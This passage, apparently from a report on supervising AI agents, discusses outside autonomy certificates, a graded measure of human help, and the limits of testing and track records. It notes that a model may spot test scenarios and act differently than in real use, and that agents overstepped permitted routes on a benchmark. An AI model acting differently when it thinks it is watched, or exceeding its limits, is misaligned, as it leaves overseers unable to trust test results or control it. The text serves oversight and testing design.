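Customers and regulators may not trust a company's tests of its own system. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

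To obtain a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a different environment, although minor updates might get a faster review.

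Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring how much human help an agent needs. The evaluator first chooses a success threshold, such as completing 80% of a set of tasks.

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the threshold, it rates L5, the highest level.
2. If it doesn't, a person gives it basic help, such as approvals and rejections, and it tries again.
3. The person provides more help in each round, moving on to advice and then to shared work, until the agent reaches the threshold.
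4. Records of the help that the person gave determine the agent's level.

This can take five rounds, so an evaluator may save time by starting at the level that seems most likely.

The evaluation would help a company decide how many people an agent needs. But it is poorly suited to the certificates, because it measures what an agent can do alone, not whether its design keeps it below a certain level. A certifier would also have to check that an agent designed to consult a person stops to do so and can't continue without an answer. That check is closer to the scope and escalation tests.

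Certification alone wouldn't establish that a system is supervised. An outside certifier can test the agent, but it can't know whether a customer will have anyone watching at two in the morning, so whoever deploys the agent would still have to run the halt drills.

### What testing can't settle

Test cases may not resemble the cases that matter. Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and an attacker will look for the others. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Human auditors judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of the 20 tasks they checked from Cao and colleagues' benchmark, so some agents may have overstepped on tasks that offered no good alternative. Adding every real incident and near miss to the test set helps, but the set will always lag behind events.

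An AI model may recognize a test from invented company names or unusually tidy data. It might then act more carefully than usual, or more recklessly if it treats the situation as fake. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by hiding test cases among ordinary alerts, and they can compare the system's behavior in tests with its behavior in production. Human analysts also watch more closely when they know about a drill.

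Scope tests are much less vulnerable to this, because a firewall that enforces a fixed limit behaves the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. This is a strong reason to put as much control as possible into simple programs outside the model.

Jarmak notes that a track record describes one combination of model, prompts and surrounding software, so it may no longer hold if any of them changes. Ghanem likewise recommends remeasuring the coincident-failure ratio whenever either model changes.

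Frequent updates can make a long record impossible to build. Suppose the shop wants 3,000 blocks placed without a failure, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. At 30 blocks a day, its system needs 100 days. If the supplier updates the model every 60 days, no version will be in use long enough to reach 3,000.

The shop could refuse updates for longer, though this might leave known flaws in place. It could also replay thousands of recorded and planted cases overnight after each update, and require approval for each block until the new version passes. Tests of the firewall's limits would remain valid if the firewall and its settings hadn't changed. The halt drills would need repeating, because a model that makes new kinds of errors may be harder to supervise even if it makes fewer errors overall.
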